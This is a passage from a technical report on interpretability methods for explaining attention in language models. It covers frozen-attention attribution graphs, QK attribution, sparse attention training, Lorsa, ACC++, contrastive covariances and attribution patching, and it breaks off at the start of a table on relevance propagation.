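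The researchers had to look outside the graph to find three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but they could only conjecture about the rest of the mechanism. In their preferred account, the model copies the letter B to the tokens of "1945", and the last position then attends to whichever answer carries a "correct answer" feature and retrieves the letter from there. Alternatively, the model may tag the letter and the year with a shared label and use it to attend straight back to the letter. In both accounts, the values carry the letters, and knowledge of the date affects only the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues later found "correct answer" features among the causes of the relevant heads' attention.

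The acronym prompt is harder to judge. In its graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". The prompt already contains the N, so the model has no letter left to take from "National". The word could still affect attention patterns by helping heads find where the remaining letters begin. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it does, but the graph would look the same if the word had no effect at all. Their perturbation experiments can't distinguish these cases because they also hold the attention patterns at their original values.

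### Signs that attention is the missing cause

The clearest sign that a cause acts through queries and keys is a direct edge from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study a wide range of Haiku's behaviors. It lists completions that copy an earlier word among the cases where the method gives no insight, because the graph shows little besides that edge.

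Other direct edges can be more informative than the one from "Sally" to "Sally", which shows only that the word was there to copy. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph has a direct edge from "Michael Jordan" features to the "basketball" logit. This edge is part of the explanation because the heads' OV circuits link the player to the sport.

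Prompts that list the possible answers deserve the same suspicion, including prompts like the one about John and Mary, where both names appear in the text and the model has to pick one. One check is to imagine the same question with the correct answer in a different place. If the new graph would be the old one with the letters or names swapped, the graph doesn't explain why the model chose its answer.

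A graph may also be missing causes that act through queries and keys if it has hardly any features between the prompt and the output, or if a word that clearly matters to the task has almost no influence. High replacement and completeness scores don't rule this out, because both are close to 1 when a logit gets nearly all its input directly from a prompt token, even if the graph explains almost nothing.

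Sometimes the graph contains an edge but doesn't explain it. Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). The original graph contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but nothing that explained the reversal. The researchers guessed that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they couldn't confirm this from the graph or explain how such heads become active on this prompt. The graph also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge is a sum over paths through many heads.

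Comparing two prompts that differ in one word can reveal a cause that acts through queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. For yellow, a feature for plausible properties leads to "Yes". For red, a feature for discordant statements leads to "No". Both features get strong input from the word "banana". The "banana" features behind that input differ somewhat, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. The edges from "banana" to the two features run through different heads, and which heads attend to "banana" depends on the color. If similar sources lead to opposite conclusions, the analyst should look for the cause in the attention patterns.

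All these signs point to effects that the graph misses. It is harder to spot when the graph credits a source that makes no difference or gives an effect the wrong sign, because the edge is of ordinary size and looks like any other. Detecting these errors requires an intervention that lets the attention patterns change.

### The case for freezing attention anyway

Ameisen and colleagues judge their method harshly on this point. They report many cases where fixed attention patterns make the graphs "essentially useless".

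Ameisen and colleagues also defend freezing attention patterns as a deliberate choice. They follow Elhage and colleagues in separating what a model does with its attention patterns from why it has them, so an analyst can still study the QK circuits afterwards. They present case studies where they think attention is not the crux of the computation.

Addition is a good example. To complete "calc: 36+59=", the model has to attend to both numbers, which is unsurprising. The interesting question is how it combines them, and the graph addresses this by showing one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The match isn't perfect, since suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts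 92.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with "Austin", and we can also find out whether it goes through Texas without explaining its attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A frozen graph leaves out what causes the attention patterns on this prompt. In another model, Gemma-2 2B, Franco and colleagues traced some of this routing to heads that link "state" to "containing" and then "containing" to "Dallas".

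The weakness of the defense is that an analyst has to decide whether routing matters before having any information about it. The graph can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues observe that in many pruned graphs the final position has nodes in every layer, while earlier positions have nodes only in the early layers. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves information from earlier tokens early on and then does much of the remaining computation at the final position. That may be true, but freezing could also produce some of the same shape. If a middle-layer feature at an earlier position affects the output only through a later head's keys, pruning removes it, and the position appears inactive from that layer on.

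Later researchers, including Hanna and Ameisen, still freeze attention. *DifFRACT* calls tracing the attention probabilities back to features a separate, harder problem, and accepts the restriction to keep the method tractable.

### How common such prompts are

Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is the crux "across a wide variety of prompts", and Kamath and colleagues write that the missing QK information makes the graphs useless for "many prompts", but neither paper gives a count.

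The closest figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this difficult to quantify precisely. We can't use the other three quarters to estimate how often attention is the cause, because they include every kind of failure, such as unusual prompts full of error nodes and long chains of reasoning that lose information at each step. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, so even the overall rate may not hold for ordinary text.

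Most of this experience also comes from short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. A longer prompt gives each head more positions to attend to and usually contains more passages that could supply an answer, so a larger share of cases may well depend on attention.

A proper count would need a random sample of prompts, including long ones. For each prompt, researchers would measure the effect of removing words or features twice, once with the attention patterns free to change and once with them frozen. They would then record how often the two effects differ substantially or have opposite signs.

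## Tracing why an attention head attended where it did

A frozen attribution graph can show that a head copied "Sally" but not why the head attended to "Sally". The head's attention scores determine where it attends. Kamath and colleagues recover much of the explanation by splitting each score into additive parts, a method they call QK attribution.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is easier to split than an attention weight because it comes before the softmax, as a plain product of the query at the attending position $i$ and the key at the attended position $j$. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream writes each stream vector as a sum of features, a constant bias $b$, and an error $e$ for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce:

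$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + b + e_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the vector of feature $m$ and $a_{im}$ is its activation at position $i$. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and the normalization scales $s_i$ and $s_j$ saved from the run, the score is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{s_i s_j} = \sum_{m,n} \frac{a_{im}\,a_{jn}\; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n}{s_i s_j} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

For one head and one pair of positions, the steps are:

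1. Run the model and save the stream and the normalization scale at both positions.
2. Apply the autoencoder to both stream vectors, list the active features, and compute the two errors.
3. Divide every piece by the saved scale at its position. Fold any learned weights of the normalization into $W_{QK}$ and its biases into $b$.
4. Multiply each query-side piece by each key-side piece through $W_{QK}$.
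5. Check that the products add up to the head's real score.
6. Rank the pairs by magnitude and keep their signs.

With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for one pair of positions, so the method is useful only if a few pairs supply most of the score.

Kamath and colleagues give an example in which several independent pairs matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The table shows how the score from the last "Mary" to "Sue" might split. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows what they found.

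| Query side (last "Mary") | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key: bias | Key: error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| bias | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| error | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

"Mary" pairs with "token after Mary", and the two aunt-name features pair with each other, but the cross terms between these pairs are close to zero. The query-side bias also pairs with the name feature, so the head has some tendency to attend to names whatever the current word is.

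Each number belongs to a pair of features, one from the query and one from the key, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which side to credit. The row and column sums give the effect of removing a single feature while the normalization scales stay fixed. Removing "Mary" from the query lowers the score by 2.4, and removing "token after Mary" from the key lowers it by 2.3. Removing both lowers it by only 2.7, because both sums include the 2.0 that the two features contribute as a pair.

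Researchers used this idea before it had its current name. In 2024, Ge and colleagues decomposed query-key interactions into autoencoder features, and other researchers did the same with features of autoencoders trained on attention outputs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, from the same period, trained its dictionaries to keep the number of interacting pairs small. The closest precursor that Kamath and colleagues cite studied prompts like the one about John and Mary, for which earlier manual work had identified the important heads.

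### Head loadings

On a new prompt, nobody knows in advance which heads to explain. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carried it.

This division is hard to compute in a transcoder graph. At each layer between two features, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of $H$ heads, so $L$ layers allow $(H+1)^L$ routes. With 12 heads per layer, there are about 370,000 routes through 5 layers and 138 billion through 10, without counting the different positions a route can visit. One backward pass gives the sum over all the routes but not the separate terms, and cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem.

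The solution is to place nodes so densely that no edge can pass through two heads in a row. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

- Multi-token transcoders replace an attention layer with features that a weighted mix of the layer's heads carries between positions.
- Autoencoders on the output of every attention layer add new nodes next to the transcoder features.
- Autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer take the place of transcoders, and edges connect only adjacent layers.

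They chose residual-stream autoencoders because the other two options accumulated errors from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions. Without transcoders, attribution through MLPs is no longer linear, so edges through an MLP have to use its gradient. That gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input and may poorly predict the effect of removing a feature altogether. Edges through MLPs are therefore less reliable than in transcoder graphs, although the new graphs explain attention better.

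The loading of head $h$ on an edge from feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to feature $t$ at position $p_t$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot A^h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' vectors, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $A^h$ is the attention weight that the target position gives to the source position. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the residual connection.

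For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3. Head A has an OV product of 0.4 and an attention weight of 0.9, so its loading is 2 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.16. Head B has a larger OV product of 0.5 but an attention weight of only 0.1, so its loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The analyst would run QK attribution on head A because its loading is larger.

This selection misses heads that mattered because they did not attend somewhere, since their loadings are close to zero. A second prompt on which such a head does attend can reveal it, as happened with the prompts about the color of a banana.

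### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the output. These heads' attention scores came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys made the model predict generic aunt names.

Kamath and colleagues also traced the earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" reaches the position of "Sally". Most edges between the two words connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones run through the same heads. In these heads, "first name" features in the query pair with "title preceding name" features in the key, which respond to words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads' scores depend at least partly on what the previous word is, although researchers usually describe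 such heads as attending one position back.

For the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The relevant features were "opposite" on the query side and "adjective" on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made the model predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible" instead of "grand". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. This supports the earlier guess about heads that turn a meaning into its opposite and explains how they become active on this prompt.

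The original graph couldn't be used to test two accounts of the multiple-choice prompt about the end of World War II. QK attribution showed that "correct answer" features in the keys pair with two things on the query side. One is the bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers at all times. The other is a feature that strengthens this tendency, which *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes as a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the text of answer B, and in further runs also injected them into answer A or answer C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism.

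The most surprising case comes from prompts that ask whether a banana is yellow or red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's color and compares it with the color in the question, as one would expect. For the concordance heads, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" features lowers it. For the discordance heads, the signs are reversed.

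They tested this on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head flipped the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

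The same heads respond to arithmetic. Haiku accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". At "23", the query contains features for numbers 5 apart. Pairing these features with a "5" in the key raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while a "6" does the reverse. Here too, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model works out the sum before judging the equation.

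Luger and colleagues later used QK attribution to explain attention that looks senseless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair was an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a "Zambian" feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the "Zambian" feature at the position of "a".

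To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The attention weight fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The head therefore seems to respond to mismatches between places. In 98% of 185 constructed sentences that list four cities of a country and one foreign city, it attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. However, many of its strongest examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit this description, and Luger and colleagues don't regard it as a full account of the head.

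### Limits of QK attribution

QK attribution explains attention scores, but a head's output depends on attention weights, which depend on how each position's score compares with the others. In the invented example, the aunt-name features contribute 2.0 of the 4.0 that "Sue" receives. Suppose the first "Mary" in the text, also an aunt's name, receives the same 2.0 from the same features and has a total score of 1.0. If these are the only two positions, "Sue" scores 3.0 higher and gets a weight of 0.95. The aunt-name features contribute nothing to that gap, although they rank near the top for "Sue". "Token after Mary" contributes 2.3 of the gap, and differences in the bias and error columns contribute the other 0.7.

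An analyst can correct for this by making the same table for the strongest competing position and subtracting it from the first. All the necessary terms are available, including the negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. Luger and colleagues still described the problem as open in May 2026. Their example is a head that attends to A if it is present and to B otherwise, simply because A scores higher. Looking at one pair of positions at a time would not reveal this rule.

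Position is also hard to account for. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so $W_{QK}$ changes with the distance between the words. If an analyst uses the matrix for the actual distance, the pairs still sum to the score, but none of them represents the distance itself. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their study of induction, although they expect it to matter when a text mentions several people with titles and the head has to attend to the most recent one.

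Errors can also end a trace early. The "correct answer" features that direct attention appear, from the graph, to activate on "1945" by combining features for the year with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hide the inputs from other words, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further. A large entry in an error row or column of the QK table is likewise a part of the score that nobody can interpret.

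Finally, an attribution can be correct for one prompt without showing what the head does in general, so a general claim about a head needs many prompts. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part to the first. Its QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried all these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The multiple-choice head also helps copy sentiment labels and the names of speakers in a dialogue, and none of its strongest examples in ordinary text are multiple-choice questions.

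### Making attention sparse

A different approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to zero. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at a chosen target. The pressure towards sparsity rises when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above.

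| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In the sparse GPT-2, a head averages far fewer than one active connection per query, so most heads do nothing at most positions. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse model to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, compared with 61 in the original model.

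They then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten pruned attribution graphs. To find a head's contribution to an edge, they computed the edge with and without that head blocked and took the difference. This covers all routes through the head without listing them, but a route that passes through two heads counts towards both. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to reach 90% of the attribution for an average edge. Skipping closed gates, which contribute exactly zero, cut the time per graph from hours to minutes.

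On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five key-query pairs in the sparse model, each in a different late head, carried 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". The original model needed more than forty heads to carry the same share. Draye and colleagues found that the queries depended mainly on features for bracketed words, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". They see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' result for the French prompt, but the agreement is only partial, because in Haiku the "opposite" features that mattered were in the query.

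The main drawback is that the result explains the sparse model and may not explain the original, because training allows the model to reorganize its attention and reach the same answer through a different mechanism. The method therefore suits someone who can switch to the sparse model better than someone who must explain an output an existing model has already produced. The attribution results also come only from GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B was too expensive.

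### Replacing the attention layers

Transcoders replace MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) does something similar for attention layers. He, Wang and colleagues designed Lorsa for cases where one head does several unrelated jobs or several heads share one job (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2025). They found that about 25% of Lorsa's learned units were spread across several original heads. An attribution that treats each original head separately would split such a unit.

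A Lorsa layer is trained to reproduce the output of the original attention layer. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream at earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position. Only the most active heads at each position contribute to the output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
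| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 and 18 million | 64 and 512 million |

For "36+62=", six such heads in Llama-3.1-8B bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. Of the three for the first number, one is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

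Performance dropped when He, Wang and colleagues gave Lorsa's small heads low-dimensional queries and keys, so they kept the original dimension and let 64 or 128 heads share each QK circuit. Heads that share a circuit often do related things, but sometimes they have no clear connection. Most Lorsa heads were inactive, and early attempts to find heads that affect later heads' queries or keys failed. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of autoencoders trained on the same layers, so combining the two methods may not recover what each one misses.

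Multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' frozen attention patterns, as Luger and colleagues point out, while Lorsa learns new QK circuits. Researchers can therefore use these circuits to trace why Lorsa attends where it does, but the original layer may compute its attention differently even when the outputs match.

OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs, and calls the result a complete replacement model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs using this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. Each active Lorsa head is a node in the graph. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a node for a head displays its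 strongest pairs of query and key features, along with marginal contributors. These contributors correspond to the row and column sums in the "Aunt Mary Sue" table. This is the most convenient way to try QK attribution without training anything, but it is only available for this one small model.

### Working backwards from a single run

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, needs no replacement model and no training. It asks which parts of the stream one would have to remove to stop a head from attending to a given word. The search for causes in the query goes as follows:

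1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token embedding.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix, which gives matched directions for queries and keys. Project each component's output onto each query direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
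4. Score the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient of the attention weight along a path instead of using it at a single point.
5. Remove the candidate with the highest score, recompute the softmax, and repeat until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ searches for causes in the keys in a similar way, but removes signals from all the positions that compete for attention. It then applies the same procedure to the attention heads that produced the selected signals, and continues back through the model.

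Because ACC++ recomputes the softmax, it attributes nothing to signals that raise all positions' scores equally. If either of two causes alone would keep the head's attention on a word, ACC++ finds both, because it continues searching until the attention weight has fallen.

The method's predecessor, from Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), used a linear substitute for the softmax and selected components and directions separately. Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts like the one about John and Mary. The newer method's circuits were smaller, averaging 154 connections instead of 639 in GPT-2 small and 215 instead of 7,086 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals use a single direction of the QK matrix.

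These directions come from the weights, so people may not be able to interpret them. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell such texts from random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance to pass. The share was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

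The descriptions can still be informative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small write a signal at "Kelly" whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". A later head attends to "Kelly" because of this signal and copies the name to the output. If the correct name comes first in the pair, this signal can't identify it, and the same head receives different signals about parallel structure. A list of important heads would be much the same for both prompts, so it wouldn't show this difference.

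ACC++ cannot trace through MLPs, so the trace ends when an MLP writes the signal that directs attention, even though that MLP may have done the interesting part of the computation. In the trace for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an MLP in Gemma-2 2B writes the signal that makes a late head attend to "Dallas", and the circuit doesn't show why the MLP wrote it. QK attribution inside an attribution graph can continue through such a step, but it is subject to the weaknesses of the graph's MLP edges. ACC++ also relies on a heuristic threshold for the attention weight, and a different threshold could change which signals count as causes.

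### Testing for a feature named in advance

If the analyst already suspects what a head responds to, there is a cheaper option. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts and sort the pairs by whether the suspected feature matches. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

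If the two groups are otherwise the same on average, only the effect of the match remains. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ shows how many dimensions the feature has and which directions it occupies in the queries and keys.

They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' key components in these five dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use something else.

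A second test used prompts that put nine objects into nine lettered boxes and ask which box holds, say, the jam. A head could find the box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam" itself. Lee and colleagues found nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The order component usually had two or three dimensions, and the word-identity component had nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

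Once the analyst knows the directions for order and word identity, they can split the query into a part for each and a remainder. Multiplying each part by the keys splits every position's score into the same three parts. The remainder's contribution is the part of the score that the suspected features don't account for, and it is easy to miss in a list of top-ranked pairs. If the directions for two features overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever feature the analyst removes first.

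The method requires no training or dictionary, but it finds only features that someone has thought to test. In a small trained head, it also failed to recover the correct number of dimensions when the features needed more than the head had. It identifies what in the query and key produced a high score, but doesn't trace which earlier components put it there.

### The normalization scale inside attention

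A head reads a normalized stream, so every score contains two normalization scales, one from the query's position and one from the key's. The scale at the query's position divides all the scores for that query. A component that lengthens the stream there shrinks all of these scores and spreads the attention more evenly, much as an entropy neuron flattens the output distribution. Suppose, as before, that "Sue" has a score of 4 and "Mary" a score of 1, and ignore biases. If a component doubles the length of the stream at the query's position, the scores fall to 2 and 0.5, and the weight on "Sue" falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A longer stream at a key's position shrinks only that key's score.

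Most of the methods give such a component no credit because they still freeze the scale.

| Method | What it identifies | What it requires | Normalization scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues) | pairs of features | autoencoders for every layer | frozen |
| Sparse post-training (Draye and colleagues) | features that affect the few remaining key-query pairs | further training of the model, and transcoders | frozen |
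| Lorsa and complete replacement models | pairs of features for each small head | a trained replacement for every attention layer, and transcoders | has to be frozen for additive shares |
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | directions written by earlier heads and MLPs | one run of the model | held constant |
| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | directions for a feature named in advance | many prompts with and without a match | already contained in the queries and keys |

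Kamath and colleagues linearize the normalization before multiplying out the attention score. Draye and colleagues freeze every nonlinearity when they compute an edge. Lorsa takes the same normalized input as the layer it replaces, so the normalization scale matters only when an analyst traces its scores back to earlier features. The shares assigned to those features add up to the score only if the scale is constant. ACC++ recomputes the softmax after each removal, but its formulas treat the score as a plain product of summed component outputs, which is correct only for a fixed scale.

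Contrastive covariances require no freezing, because they start from queries and keys that the model has already computed from the normalized stream. For the same reason, they can't attribute a change of scale to the component that caused it. Entropy neurons can be identified by comparing the effect of an ablation on the loss when normalization scales are free and when they are frozen. The same ablation can show whether a component spreads or sharpens attention if the analyst compares attention weights instead of losses.

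## Choosing between freezing, gradients and relevance rules

An attribution graph gives no credit to a feature that acts only through a head's keys, because a stop-gradient blocks the backward pass at the attention pattern. Deleting the stop-gradients lets the gradient pass through the softmax and the normalization, so a component can get credit for the attention it attracts and for changing the normalization scale.

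Researchers call this attribution patching. It approximates activation patching with a gradient instead of a rerun:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a-a')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation on the prompt, $a'$ is its replacement, usually taken from another prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit or another measure of the output. Setting $a'$ to zero estimates the effect of removing the component. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for every component, while activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, report 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

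### Why the gradient fails in a saturated head

A gradient measures only the local slope, and the softmax is almost flat once a head attends almost entirely to one position. In the earlier two-position head, position A has value 1, B has value 0, and one key feature accounts for A's entire score lead of $\Delta$. The slope of A's weight $p$ with respect to A's score is $p(1-p)$, so the feature's estimated effect is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$.

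| Points from the feature | Weight on A | Slope | Gradient estimate | True effect | Frozen credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0 |

The stronger feature gets about a fourteenth of the weaker one's credit. The estimate peaks at 0.22, for a feature worth about 1.5 points, and then falls towards zero while the true effect keeps rising towards 0.5. So a tiny gradient isn't evidence that a key feature is unimportant.

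Computing the gradient on the run without the feature, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for a related method, overestimates the effect instead. In that run the two positions tie and the slope is 0.25, so the 6-point feature gets an estimate of 1.5, three times its true effect. Averaging the slope over ten steps, as integrated gradients does, gives a much closer estimate of 0.42 but needs ten backward passes.

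Overestimates do less harm than missed effects if the analyst tests the top candidates by activation patching, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. Patching exposes an overestimate, but the analyst never tests a component whose estimate is near zero.

### Gradients through the normalization

If the gradient passes through the final normalization, multiplying a component's output by it gives exactly the small-component approximation from the discussion of DLA. These products sum to zero, so they can't divide up the logit, but for a small component they usually estimate the direct effect better than the frozen share does.

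For large changes, freezing can be more accurate than using the gradient. Kramár and colleagues compare them in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If (0, 1) replaces (1, 0), the true output is (0, 1). A frozen scale predicts this exactly, because both vectors have length 1, while the gradient predicts (1, 1). If (1.1, 0) replaces (1, 0) instead, the true output stays at (1, 0), as the gradient predicts, but the frozen scale gives (1.1, 0). For replacements up to twice as long as the original, freezing is more accurate whenever the angle between the two vectors exceeds 60 degrees. At smaller angles it is often less accurate. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing to help with patching the whole residual stream, but not with patching single heads or neurons. They didn't test this on real models.

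### Recomputing the softmax

Their improved method, AtP\*, avoids the saturation error for queries and keys by calculating the softmax exactly:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. For each query, compute the attention weights that result from the second prompt's query and the first prompt's keys.
3. For each key, compute the weights that result from swapping in that key alone.
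4. Multiply each change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights.

In the two-position head, removing the 6-point feature lowers the weight on A by 0.50, and the gradient with respect to that weight is A's value of 1, so the estimate is 0.50, which is correct. In a real model, the approximation starts after the softmax, so nonlinearities in later layers still cause errors.

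Step 3 requires only one new number for each query-key pair, because changing one key's score leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to one another. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fixed proportions also make the two-position head a fair model of a longer prompt, since the other positions can be treated as one when only one key changes.

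In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and countries, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. The correction fixed much of this, but it applies only when the patched item is a query or a key. The estimate for a neuron several layers earlier still relies on the ordinary gradient through every later softmax.

AtP\* also addresses errors caused by cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the 0.9 reduction by 10%, the estimated effect is only 0.01. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass, setting a different layer's gradient to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the analyst reuses intermediate results. The average doesn't show whether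 the component raised or lowered the output, because absolute values discard the sign.

Kramár and colleagues tested how well these methods rank components, but not whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate. Their results support using AtP\* to find candidate components, but not to report how much each one contributed.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers, requires the relevance scores in each layer to sum to the logit. It starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it backward through the network. Each layer divides all the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

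Nonlinear operations break this conservation, and researchers have devised a special rule for each. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules for transformers:

| Operation | Relevance rule | Equivalent in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
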